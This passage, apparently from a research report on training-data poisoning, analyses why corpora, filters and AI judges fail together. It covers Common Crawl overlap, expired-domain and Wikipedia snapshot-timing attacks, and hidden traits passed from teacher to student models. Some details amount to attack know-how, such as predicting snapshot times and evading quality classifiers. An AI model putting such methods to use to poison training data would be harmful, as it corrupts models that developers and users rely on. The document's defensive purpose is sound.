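Suppose two teams clean the same web crawl. Using both corpora protects against an insider who adds documents to one of them, because the other won't contain those documents. It doesn't protect against a page that an attacker poisoned before the crawler fetched it, unless one team's filter happens to reject the page. How much the second filter helps depends on how the developer uses the two corpora. Suppose each filter keeps 5.5 per cent of planted comments, as in Graf and colleagues' estimate. If the filters' decisions were unrelated and the developer kept only what both teams kept, about 0.3 per cent would survive, so the attacker would need about 18 times as many comments as with one filter. But if the developer trains one model on each corpus and looks for agreement between the models, the same poisoned documents don't have to survive both filters, so a single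 campaign could supply enough for both corpora.

An encyclopedia and its translation may have different publishers and editors, but the translation takes its facts from the original. Using both protects against an edit made to one version after the translation is finished. It may also protect against poison that depends on exact wording, although translators usually copy invented names and codes unchanged, and either could be a trigger. It doesn't protect against false claims already in the original. If the original gives the wrong date for a battle, the translation will too, because a translator has little reason to check it.

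Comparing two snapshots of a live page taken months apart can expose an attack that can defeat the two teams, even though both snapshots have the same publisher and origin. Carlini and colleagues described how an attacker could time a Wikipedia edit to land just before a snapshot. If a volunteer reverts the edit before the second snapshot, only the first will contain it. The attacker can respond by repeating the edit just before the second snapshot, which takes little effort, or by making a change that nobody notices. An attacker who buys the lapsed domain behind a page can alter all later snapshots, so the comparison helps only if the first one predates the purchase. Most differences between snapshots will be honest updates.

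Using two labelling firms that share contractors still protects against a dishonest manager or a break-in at one firm, but not against a dishonest worker who takes jobs from both. One worker could plausibly write enough poisoned examples for each firm, since fewer than 100 were enough in Souly and colleagues' attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

The last pair is text from two "student" models that both learned from the output of a third, "teacher" model. The pair withstands poison in data that only one student saw, but not a trait that the teacher passes to both. Inspecting the teacher's text may not reveal such a trait, as Clarke and colleagues showed with lists of numbers. There is also indirect evidence that related models make the same ordinary mistakes. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shops, used 21 configurations of AI models as judges. Errors correlated at 0.53 between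 judges from the same model family and at 0.34 between judges from different families. The study did not establish how much of the correlation came from shared training data.

### What a common cause does to a majority vote

A common cause is a single event that corrupts several sources at once. Even an unlikely common cause can account for most of the risk that remains after a majority vote.

Suppose a developer has five sources, each with a 5 per cent chance of corruption, and follows the majority. If the failures are unrelated, the chance that at least three sources are corrupt is

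10(0.05)³(0.95)² + 5(0.05)⁴(0.95) + (0.05)⁵ ≈ 0.12 per cent.

Now suppose that a fifth of each source's risk comes from a common cause. There is a 1 per cent chance that one event corrupts all five. Otherwise each source fails separately with probability q, where 0.01 + 0.99q = 0.05, so q is about 4.04 per cent and each source's total risk is still 5 per cent. The majority then fails with probability

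0.01 + 0.99·[10q³(1 − q)² + 5q⁴(1 − q) + q⁵] ≈ 1.06 per cent.

This is about nine times the earlier figure, although no single source has become riskier. The table shows the effect of adding sources.

| Number of sources | Majority fails, unrelated failures | Majority fails, a fifth of the risk shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 0.72% | 1.47% |
| 5 | 0.12% | 1.06% |
| 9 | 0.003% | 1.001% |

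Adding sources cannot bring the last column below 1 per cent, because the common cause corrupts the new sources too. In this example, a developer with five sources would gain far more by halving the chance of the common cause, which would cut the total to about 0.56 per cent, than by adding four more sources. Even if only a fiftieth of each source's risk is shared, the majority of five fails 0.21 per cent of the time, nearly double the figure for unrelated failures.

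For pooling, the same common cause lowers the chance of including a corrupted source from 22.6 to 19.4 per cent.

### The effective number of sources

The usual measure of overlap is the effective number of sources, which is the number of fully independent sources that would give as much information as the correlated ones at hand. Suppose that n sources each estimate the same quantity, with error variance σ² and a correlation of r between any two errors. The variance of their average is σ²[1 + (n − 1)r]/n, whereas the average of m unrelated estimates has variance σ²/m. Setting these equal gives

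m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Five sources with r = 0.5 are worth about 1.7 independent sources (5/3). As n grows, m approaches 1/r, which is 2 here, so no number of sources with that correlation can be worth more than two independent ones.

In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) found that dependent sources are equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. In *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments*, Jacobs (1995) reached a similar result for experts whose opinions overlap. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) credits the formula for this smaller number to Leslie Kish's 1965 work and applies it to panels of AI models that judge other models' answers.

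Kohli asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The models were wrong on 28 to 36 per cent of 1,000 items. If their errors had been unrelated apart from the effect of item difficulty, a majority vote would have been right about 94 per cent of the time. It was right 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best single model. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong about one time in eleven.

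*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured panels of models that choose the better of two responses. In a panel of three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, each model was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The average error correlation was 0.42 among leading models from different companies and 0.40 among three models from Google, so using models from different companies made almost no difference in this case.

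| Panel | Judges | Average correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, seven model families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues, five open models with two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, three leading models | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| *SynthAVE*, all configurations | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

These correlations are between models' errors, not between corruptions of training corpora, so the numbers don't apply directly to data poisoning. They do suggest that a developer shouldn't assume sources will fail independently just because they come from different companies.

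The formula describes how precise an average is, and it can mislead about how often a majority fails. In the common-cause example above, the correlation between any two sources' failures is 0.19, so five sources have an effective number of 2.8. Yet a majority of them fails 1.06 per cent of the time, compared with 0.72 per cent for three unrelated sources. If instead there is a 12.5 per cent chance that an attacker corrupts exactly two of the five sources, chosen at random, and nothing else goes wrong, each source still has a 5 per cent risk of failure. The correlation rises slightly to 0.21 and the effective number falls to 2.7, but a majority never fails.

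Hossain and colleagues found the same problem in their data. When errors were concentrated in a subgroup of judges, the measured correlation could fall even as the majority became less reliable. They warn that the effective number doesn't predict the accuracy of a majority vote. It is even less informative about an attack, because it depends on how often sources have failed together, not on how hard it would be to make them do so.

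### Separate teams, shared mistakes

The classic evidence that separately produced work can still fail in related ways comes from software. In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification, and the system runs all the versions and follows the majority. The method works best if the versions fail independently.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written independently also fail independently. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They could consult any reference books but were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight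 and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

Every program was right on more than 99 per cent of inputs, and six never failed. But two or more programs failed on 1,255 inputs. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would give about 127 such inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post that reanalysed the data. The gap is about 100 standard deviations. At least three programs failed on 704 of the 1,255 inputs, and eight failed on two of them.

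About half of the 45 faults occurred in more than one program, and Knight and Leveson's preliminary analysis found that every shared fault appeared in programs from both universities. One shared fault involved checking whether three points lie on a straight line. If they do, the angle at one of the points is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student overlooked one of these cases. One program with this mistake failed on 231 inputs and another on 37, all among the 231. Knight and Leveson attributed this fault to a weak understanding of geometry, and another to a weak understanding of numerical analysis. They did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to correct.

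Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how this can happen without any contact between programmers. Let θ(x) be the proportion of all possible programmers whose program would fail on input x. Choose two programmers at random. The chance that both programs fail on a random input is

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ),

where E is the average over inputs and Var is the variance. Independence would give only the first term. The two are equal only if θ is the same for practically every input, which means that no input is harder than any other. Suppose instead that 99 per cent of inputs are so easy that nobody fails, and each programmer fails on 10 per cent of the rest. Each program then fails on 0.1 per cent of inputs. Two programs fail together on 0.01 per cent, which is 100 times what independence predicts.

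The same reasoning applies to corpora if x is a factual question and θ(x) is the proportion of possible corpora that give the wrong answer. θ(x) is high when the wrong answer is a popular myth, so two corpora may well both give it even if they have no page in common.

In Eckhardt and Lee's model, voting can still reduce failures when versions don't fail independently. In one example, each version fails on an average of two in 10,000 inputs. Voting among five versions cuts the failure rate about a hundredfold, whereas it would fall more than 100,000-fold if the versions failed independently. In other examples, more than half of programmers' versions fail on a few particular inputs. Adding versions then makes the system more likely to fail on those inputs, and its overall failure rate can't drop below a fixed floor.

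### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and several of his former students argued that Knight and Leveson had tested a casual classroom process, not the method itself. They also objected that 200 tests were too few. They pointed to their own experiment at UCLA, where six teams worked in six languages. Testers removed 82 faults before the programs were accepted, and only one pair was identical.

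Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, nearly five years after their first report. They noted that the UCLA group had counted identical faults without testing whether the programs failed on the same inputs. Different faults can still cause failures on the same input, and only the failures affect a voter. They also cited a NASA experiment with 20 programs from four universities and 921,000 inputs. It used a method close to the critics' own, and one of the critics took part, but its results also contradicted independence. This was the stronger part of the reply because the experiment tested the critics' explanation.

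Voting greatly reduced failures in Knight and Leveson's experiment, but by less than it would have if the programs had failed independently. Their reply gives an average failure rate of 0.0007 for single programs and 0.00004 for groups of three, an improvement of about 17 times. Independent failures would have given the groups a rate of about 0.000001, some 40 times lower than the actual rate. Knight and Leveson had also cautioned that their result came from one small problem and didn't mean that nobody should use N-version programming.

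Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents as the programmers. Using five agents, 23 underlying models and three programming languages, they produced 69 programs, 48 of which passed the initial tests. Two or more of these 48 failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Of the 158 pairs of faulty programs from different agents, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

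Majority voting among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. The worst single program failed on 10,469 inputs, while the worst group of three failed on only 419. But voting couldn't remove an error that two of the three programs shared. Cross-checking corpora would probably have the same limit, catching mistakes found in only one source but missing those that most sources share.

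### What jury theorems require of voters

A theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785 helps explain why agreement between sources is some evidence that they are right. It concerns a group that chooses by majority between two options, one of which is correct. If each voter has the same probability of being right, above one half, and the voters' errors are independent, a larger group is more likely to choose correctly, and the probability that it does approaches 1 as the group grows.

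Voters can violate the second condition without talking to each other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), secret voting stops one vote from influencing another, but the same witness can still mislead both voters. Shared language, shared methods and even a noisy room can also make their errors correlate. Likewise, corpora that draw on the same web page can share its errors.

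One repair is to treat the common causes as given. Once we know what the witness said, the jurors' remaining errors may be unrelated. But the theorem then requires each juror to be right more than half the time in every such situation, including when the witness lied. Jurors are unlikely to be that reliable in a case that misleads all of them. The entry calls this a fundamental tension, because the description of the situation that best supports one condition, independence or reliability, makes the other implausible.

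Suppose that each corpus gives the right answer 96 per cent of the time when a shared page is clean and 10 per cent of the time when it is poisoned, and that the corpora's errors are independent given the state of the page. If the page is poisoned, a single corpus is wrong 90 per cent of the time, and a majority of five is wrong 99.1 per cent of the time. Adding sources therefore makes the majority answer more reliable when the page is clean but less reliable when it is poisoned.

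A weaker theorem avoids the conflict. It requires voters to be better than chance by any given margin at least as often as they are worse than chance by that margin. For example, situations in which each voter is right 60 per cent of the time must be at least as common as those in which each is right 40 per cent of the time. Larger groups then do better on average but don't become infallible. Eckhardt and Lee had found essentially the same condition for software in 1985. The condition is plausible for ordinary errors, since most facts on the web aren't misleading, but it offers no assurance on a particular question that an attacker has chosen because the sources are misleading on it.

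### Why past correlation doesn't limit an attacker

Accidents affect a dependency shared by several sources at some background rate, but an attacker deliberately looks for such dependencies. Suppose corrupting any one of five suppliers costs $100,000, and planting pages in the web crawl they all use costs $5,000. An attacker who overlooks the crawl must spend $300,000 to control a majority of the sources, while one who finds it can control all five for $5,000. These costs don't depend on how often the crawl has caused problems before.

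In the five-source example, the developer would have to replace the 1 per cent chance of a common cause with the chance that somebody successfully attacks the shared crawl. That chance depends on how many people know about the crawl and what they would gain from attacking it, and the developer can't learn either from past accidents. If nobody has ever poisoned the crawl, the correlation between the sources' past failures may be zero. The formula then gives an effective number of five, even though an attacker has to corrupt only the crawl.

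A clean record is also weak evidence against accidental common causes. If the 5 per cent is a yearly risk, two sources with unrelated failures will both fail in the same year about once in 400 years. With the common cause from the earlier example, they will do so about once in 86 years. The chance of ten years without a joint failure is 98 per cent if the failures are unrelated and 89 per cent with the common cause, so a clean decade is little help in telling the two cases apart. In related work at NASA, *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli concluded that experiments can't justify assuming independence where failures must be extremely rare.

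Knight and Leveson drew a practical lesson from hardware engineering. Engineers look for ways several parts could fail together, then change the design to prevent those failures or make them less likely. They don't rely on separately produced designs to avoid shared faults.

A developer could do something similar by tracing each source to its origins and finding the smallest number of origins that together feed a majority of the sources. If one crawl feeds corpora A, B and C, an encyclopedia feeds D, and a book collection feeds E, that number is one. If C draws on the encyclopedia instead, the number is two. This change adds no sources and keeps the same publishers, but an attacker must now corrupt two origins instead of one to reach a majority.

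Counting separate origins still overstates the attacker's difficulty if one method works on several of them. A flaw in widely used web software could open many unconnected sites at once, so the developer should also consider how much more effort a second break-in would take after the first. Tracing data to its origins can miss shared ones. If two corpora took the same page from different crawls, neither publisher's documentation would mention the link.

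## Shared origins in real training corpora

Some developers of open models publish what went into their training data, so outsiders can trace each source to its origin. Developers of the leading closed models disclose much less, so the evidence here comes almost entirely from open corpora. Most of the text in these corpora comes from one web archive, Common Crawl, and newer corpora often reuse parts of older ones. A developer who only compares the text of two corpora can miss nearly all of these shared origins.

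### Exact matches between corpora

In *What's in My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) compared ten corpora used to train language and image models. They hashed the text of every document and counted a document as shared when the same hash appeared in two corpora. About half of the unique documents in OpenWebText, a reconstruction of the data behind OpenAI's GPT-2, were also in The Pile, which combines text from 22 domains, because The Pile includes OpenWebText. Half of the unique documents in RedPajama, an open imitation of the data behind Meta's LLaMA, were also in C4, a filtered corpus from Common Crawl. The same 28-million-token encyclopedia of the social sciences was the longest document in both The Pile and RedPajama.

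The same method found almost no overlap between C4 and mC4-en, the English part of its multilingual successor, although the Common Crawl data used for mC4-en include the data used for C4. C4's 365 million documents could have made up as much as 9 per cent of the 3.9 billion in mC4-en, but the method found an overlap of only 0.04 per cent, or roughly 1.6 million documents. Elazar and colleagues suspect that the two pipelines formatted the text differently. Even a difference in line breaks would be enough to prevent the method from matching a shared page.

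The academic paper corpus peS2o is a cleaned version of an older corpus called S2ORC. The two share no documents with identical text, because the cleaning changed the formatting of the papers' sections.

Web addresses survive reformatting, so they show shared origins better than matching text does. C4, mC4-en and OSCAR, another corpus from Common Crawl, share 6.8 million addresses, but only 12,854 documents have identical text in all three. Some of those pages will have changed between crawls, so formatting doesn't explain the whole difference. Address matching still misses some shared origins, because only five of the ten corpora record addresses and the same article can appear at several addresses.

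### Why low overlap doesn't show separate origins

Even perfect page matching would not settle the question, because two filters can keep different pages from the same poisoned crawl. Suppose an attacker gets 10,000 poisoned pages into a crawl, and two unrelated filters each keep 5.5 per cent of them, as in the earlier example of two teams. Each corpus ends up with about 550 poisoned documents, more than twice the 250 that were enough in Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments, but only about 30 of them are in both.

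High overlap is therefore good evidence that two corpora share an origin, but low overlap is only weak evidence that their origins are separate. Overlap measures whether the same pages ended up in both corpora. A defender needs to know whether one campaign could have reached both, which can be determined only from provenance records.

### Arabic, Turkish and Hindi corpora

Near-duplicate matching finds many copies that exact matching misses. In *Mix, MinHash, and Match*, Alrashed and Orabona (2025) applied it to public corpora from seven sources for Arabic, six for Hindi and five for Turkish. They broke each document into overlapping strings of five characters and computed 112 compact fingerprints from the set of strings. Two documents counted as near-duplicates if their fingerprints implied that at least 80 per cent of their combined set of strings appeared in both. They then kept one document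 from each group.

| Language | Tokens before | Tokens after | Removed | Share of remaining tokens found in two or more sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 300.9 billion | 177.8 billion | 40.9% | 30% |
| Turkish | 307.2 billion | 167.6 billion | 45.4% | 33% |
| Hindi | 130.3 billion | 76.2 billion | 41.5% | 36% |

The column of removed tokens includes repeats within a single source, so it somewhat overstates how much the sources share. The last column counts only groups that span sources. Some text was shared much more widely, including 1.3 billion Arabic tokens that appeared in exactly five of the seven sources.

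The largest pairwise overlaps in Arabic were between multilingual C4 and CulturaX (more than 9 billion tokens) and between FineWeb-2 and HPLT 2.0 (more than 5 billion). Alrashed and Orabona treat each overlap as a sign of quality because two independent teams thought the content worth keeping. They also note that CulturaX is a cleaned merger of multilingual C4 and OSCAR. This makes independence doubtful for C4 and CulturaX, since a page may well be in both because CulturaX inherited it.

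Alrashed and Orabona also report what share of each source's documents survived the joint deduplication. Five of the seven Arabic sources kept between 53 and 65 per cent. FinePDFs, which contains text from PDF files, kept 98.5 per cent, probably because it has a separate origin. ArabicWeb24 kept 93.8 per cent, but the researchers attribute this to a pipeline that recovers pages from Common Crawl that other pipelines drop. If so, it has the same upstream origin as most of the other sources, even though it shares little text with them. The survival rates are only a rough guide, because the method keeps whichever copy it processes first, which favours sources processed earlier.

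### How much comes from Common Crawl

Common Crawl is a non-profit archive of more than 300 billion web pages and grows by three to five billion a month, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026). Its importance is easiest to see in a model with published training data. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, lists six sources for the 5.9 trillion tokens used in pretraining. The table also gives the origin of each source.

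| Source | Share of tokens | Upstream origin |
|---|---|---|
| General web pages | 76.1% | Common Crawl |
| Academic PDFs | 13.6% | The institute's own crawl |
| Computer code | 6.9% | GitHub |
| Web pages about mathematics | 2.6% | Common Crawl |
| arXiv papers | 0.9% | arXiv, by way of RedPajama |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 0.04% | Snapshots up to March 2023 |

Common Crawl supplies two of the six sources and 78.7 per cent of the tokens. Other open models rely on the web at least as heavily. According to *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), general web text makes up 79.8 per cent of the data in SmolLM3's first training stage and 92.6 per cent in Marin's. FineWeb, a popular corpus with more than 18.5 trillion tokens, comes entirely from Common Crawl (*Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling*,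 2026).

Corpora with different names can share an origin. *UltraX* (2026), a study of ways to clean pretraining text, sampled 20 billion tokens from each of five corpora. One was FineWeb, which is drawn from Common Crawl. Another was a filtered subset of FineWeb, and a third, RedPajama-v2, supplied text from ten Common Crawl snapshots. A fourth, Ultra-FineWeb, followed FineWeb's methods. These corpora were a reasonable choice for testing cleaning methods, but a developer who gave each of the five one vote would get at least three votes, a majority, from Common Crawl.

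Developers also reuse parts of older corpora. OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, drew its pretraining data from seven domains in three earlier corpora, and *OLMo-Detect* (2026) traces the arXiv papers in that data to RedPajama. Olmo 3 got its arXiv papers from a different collection, Proof-Pile-2, which had also copied them from RedPajama. An error in RedPajama's copy would therefore have reached both models, even though their documentation lists different sources.

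Old copies have the advantage that edits to the live site can't change them. Olmo 3's Wikipedia text dates from March 2023 at the latest, so later vandalism can't affect it, but any malicious edit already in the copy will stay there. Wikipedia makes up only 0.04 per cent of the mix, but that is still 4.2 million documents. Its text can also enter through Common Crawl, where its domain was among the most frequent in December 2025.

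Filters built separately can share training data. *SmolLM2* (2025), the report on another small open model, describes a 60/40 mix of FineWeb-Edu and DCLM, two filtered versions of Common Crawl. The classifier that selected DCLM's pages was trained to recognize good text using OpenHermes 2.5, a set of instructions and answers, and popular posts from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. Olmo 3's classifier was trained on the same two sources, along with two sets of chatbot conversations. An attacker who writes in the style of a popular Reddit explanation would probably have a better chance of getting past both classifiers.

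Corpora can also have separate origins. *Common Corpus* (2025) describes a multilingual collection of openly licensed text from many sources besides web crawls, and reports an overlap of less than 2 per cent of pages and 1 per cent of domain names with the 1,000 largest domains in FineWeb. This low overlap is more informative than the one between C4 and mC4-en, because Common Corpus and FineWeb also drew on different kinds of suppliers. But the check covered only FineWeb's largest domains, and a poisoned page could easily be on a small one.

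### What passes from the crawl into the corpora

Ordinary spam gives some idea of how unwanted text spreads from a shared crawl. In *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) sampled 11 open Chinese corpora, many of which derive from Common Crawl, and six yearly snapshots of Common Crawl's Chinese pages. They extracted the most frequent terms from each sample and used a language model to sort them into normal content and five kinds of pollution, mainly pornography, gambling and other spam. The percentages they report cover only terms with at least three Chinese characters, so they don't measure what share of all the text is polluted.

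Pollution in the crawl ranged from 35 per cent in 2021 and 2024 to 80 per cent in 2026. In the corpora it ranged from 0.5 per cent in the cleanest to 83 per cent in OSCAR. Good filtering evidently removes most spam, but the spam left in well-filtered corpora tended to be the same. MAPCC and SkyPile, both less than 1 per cent polluted, each contained more than half of the other's polluted terms.

The corpora seem to share little pollution. Of 106,671 polluted terms, 96.4 per cent appeared in only one corpus, and 252 appeared in at least eight. The true percentage of single-corpus terms is probably lower, because each list includes only terms that were frequent in a small sample, so a rarer term would look absent. The overlap between CulturaX and its parent, multilingual C4, fits their known history. Multilingual C4 contained 69.2 per cent of CulturaX's polluted terms, while CulturaX contained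 only 13.8 per cent of multilingual C4's. Spam is an imperfect model for poisoning, because most spammers aren't trying to get past AI developers' filters, as an attacker would be.

### Expired domains

Carlini and colleagues showed how one purchase can affect many datasets. Someone who buys a lapsed domain on an image dataset's list of addresses can serve different images to later users, while the captions in the list stay the same. The researchers priced lapsed domains in ten datasets and found that an attacker could control at least 0.01 per cent of the images in each for no more than $60 a year. In LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images.

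They also tested whether control over the images alone was enough to poison a model. For each target, they chose a picture and an unrelated object, such as an apple. In their own copy of LAION-400M, they then replaced 1,000 images whose captions mentioned the object with that picture, which changed 0.00025 per cent of the dataset. They trained a model that matches images to text on this data, and it classified the picture as the chosen object for 60 per cent of the targets. A similar attack, which made a safety filter flag harmless pictures as obscene, worked 90 per cent of the time.

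To find out how many people such an attack would reach, the researchers bought six lapsed domains for each dataset and logged the requests. They identified more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also found that people rarely downloaded the largest datasets in full and instead used them to build smaller ones. LAION-Aesthetics and the Public Multimodal Dataset, for example, consist almost entirely of images from LAION-2B-en. A developer who downloaded all three after an attacker had bought a domain would get the same replaced image three times, and a check for agreement between them would not detect it.

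Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that anyone had used this attack. They searched two datasets for domains that had changed both owner and images. The only match was a domain whose new owner served advertisements.

Text corpora from Common Crawl are less exposed because the archive stores the pages themselves, so a site's new owner can't alter past snapshots. The owner can still change what the next crawl collects, and every corpus built from that crawl may then include the change. Some deduplication rules could make this worse. Olmo 3's developers kept only the most recently crawled version of near-identical documents. If an attacker adds a sentence to an old page, that rule would discard the clean version and keep the altered one.

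### Edits timed to Wikipedia snapshots

An attacker can poison a Wikipedia snapshot by controlling a page for only a few minutes, because an edit that is live when the snapshot process reaches the article stays in that snapshot even after volunteers revert it.

The timing turns out to be predictable. English Wikipedia starts a snapshot on the 1st and 20th of each month. Several parallel jobs then work through the articles in order of their ID numbers, at a steady pace, for nearly a day. An attacker can therefore estimate when a job will copy article i from the previous snapshot:

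t_i ≈ t_0 + (t_i,prev − t_0,prev),

where t_0 is the start of the current snapshot, which Wikimedia publishes, and the terms marked "prev" are the same times for the previous one. The public edit history shows roughly when the previous copy took place. Carlini and colleagues found that most of these predictions were right to within about half an hour. About 32 per cent of reversions on English Wikipedia took longer than an hour, which leaves enough time for many edits to survive. Combining the two, they estimated that an attacker who tried once on every article could get a malicious edit into 6.5 per cent of them.

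The 6.5 per cent estimate for English Wikipedia comes from past records, not from test edits. The real figure could be lower because Wikipedia limits how fast accounts can edit and bans abusive ones. It could be higher for a few chosen articles because an attacker could try repeatedly. At 6.5 per cent, poisoning 250 articles would take about 3,800 attempts. Estimates for 35 other language editions ranged from 0.95 to 25.3 per cent, with a median of 8.2 per cent, and 22 were above the English figure, which suggests they would be easier to poison. Multilingual corpora also tend to depend more on Wikipedia.

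Developers who inherit a single Wikipedia snapshot from an older corpus, as Olmo 3's developers did, would need to get a second one from Wikipedia to expose such edits by comparing the two.

### Defences and their adoption

The hashes that Carlini and colleagues proposed for image lists stop the expired-domain attack completely, but they also reject images that have changed for harmless reasons. In their test, a user who enforced the hashes strictly would have discarded 62 per cent of the images that were still online.

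Hashes have been only partly adopted. After Carlini and colleagues contacted them, the maintainers of six datasets, including four from LAION, released hashes. The researchers also added an option to check hashes to the downloading tool that accounted for about three quarters of the traffic they had logged. But the hashes for LAION-400M are optional because, according to Carlini and colleagues, many people prefer an accurate model to a secure one. Three large datasets that appeared after the first version of their paper had no hashes.

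Carlini and colleagues suggested that Wikipedia copy articles in random order over 24 hours. Reviewers take 2.5 hours on average to detect vandalism, so about 90 per cent of articles (1 − 2.5/24) would be safe from a malicious edit timed to the snapshot. Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each snapshot for a day and apply any reversions that trusted moderators made during that time. They estimate that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism caught from 50 to 90 per cent. Both measures are weaker against subtle edits, articles with little activity, and attackers who use many accounts to restore their changes. Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the problem, but the paper doesn't report any change to the snapshots.

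### Text written by the same model

Developers increasingly train models on text written by other models, which makes those other models upstream origins too. *Diffract* (2026) lists the data used in a later stage of OLMo 2's training. It includes four sets of synthetic mathematics problems, totalling about 10.6 billion tokens, alongside 833 billion tokens of selected web pages and other material. The synthetic share is only a little over 1 per cent, but this counts only text that developers labelled as synthetic, and model-written pages collected by a web crawl usually carry no label.

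A shared model can pass on its preferences as well as its mistakes. In experiments first released in 2025 and published in *Nature* in 2026, Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a "teacher" model to love a certain animal, such as owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any output that contained anything but numbers, then fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. The student came to prefer the same animal. Clarke and colleagues' experiment with German answers, described earlier, exploits the same effect.

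Cloud and colleagues found the effect when teacher and student started from the same model, and did not find it between models with independent starting parameters. A simplified version of their theoretical argument suggests why. Suppose the student has parameters θ and the teacher has θ + εv, where v is the change that gave it the trait and ε is small. On any input, their outputs differ by about εJv, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the parameters. If training minimises the squared difference, one small step moves the student in the direction JᵀJv. The component of this step along v is proportional to

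vᵀJᵀJv = |Jv|²,

which is never negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher, or at worst not away from it, whatever the inputs are about. The argument breaks down if the two models start far apart, because the difference between their outputs then depends on much more than v.

Later experiments disagree about how far the effect extends. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B. They found that the trait passed on only when they fine-tuned a small set of added parameters (a method called LoRA), not when they trained all the parameters. The transfer also depended on context. One student model mentioned wolves in 50 per cent of its answers when tested with the same standing instructions as in training, but in only 13 per cent with none, against 9 per cent before training. The researchers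 conclude that this is an unstable way to transmit behaviour.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did get a trait to transfer when they trained all 160 million parameters of a small model. They also tested whether the teacher and student have to be related. For each pairing, they ran many students with different settings and compared them with control students, which had learned from an unbiased teacher's numbers. The second column of the table shows how many students were more likely than every control to name the animal. By chance alone, no more than about 6 per cent would be. The last column shows by how much those students typically exceeded their matched controls.

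| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise in probability, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting parameters, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different starting parameters and corpus | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

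Traits can pass between models that do not share starting parameters, but the effect is much weaker. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the students' general language ability. These models are very small, and the traits were mostly preferences for animals, with some tests on trees and colours. It is unclear whether more harmful traits would pass between large, unrelated models.

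The worst case for combining several sources is when a developer uses one model to write several datasets, fine-tunes a copy of that same model on each, and lets the copies vote. This set-up is convenient, but every copy shares its starting parameters with the model that wrote the data. Using a different model family to write each dataset should help, although Tang and colleagues' results suggest that it wouldn't remove the risk entirely.

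Narang and colleagues' method of combining fine-tuned models doesn't solve the problem of shared origins. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes it as keeping a hidden trait from showing when a minority of the datasets carry it. If one teacher model wrote all the datasets, every one could carry the trait, and the models trained on them would share it.

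## Copied and manufactured agreement

Provenance records can show that sources share a crawl or a model, but claims also spread in ways these records don't cover. A journalist might rewrite a sentence from an encyclopedia without citing it. The claim then appears on a second page, in new words, from a respectable publisher. Such agreement can arise by accident, or one party can manufacture it.

### A hoax that acquired citations

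In February 2012, a university lecturer warned a class not to rely on Wikipedia. In response, a student named Alex edited the toaster article to say that the friend sitting next to him, Alan MacMasters, had invented the toaster in Edinburgh in 1893. The BBC's *Alan MacMasters* reports that the Daily Mirror then included the MacMasters toaster in a list of great British inventions. A year later, Alex gave MacMasters his own Wikipedia article, illustrated with a doctored photograph of himself. He kept adding details, the press and other publications repeated some of them, and Alex then cited those reports in the article as evidence.

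This pattern is called circular citation. A source makes a claim, others repeat it, and the first source then cites them in support. More than a dozen books named MacMasters as the inventor of the electric toaster, a Scottish government website listed the toaster as a national achievement, and the Bank of England put him on a longlist for the £50 note. The hoax lasted until 2022, when a 15-year-old pupil noticed that the photograph looked edited and said so on an internet forum. Wikipedia's editors nominated the article for deletion within a day of hearing about it.

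A developer who compared an encyclopedia, newspapers, books and a government website in 2020 would have found that they agreed on the false claim. Comparing snapshots of Wikipedia would not have helped either, because the claim had been there for years. A close look at a single picture exposed the hoax, and a text corpus would not contain that picture.
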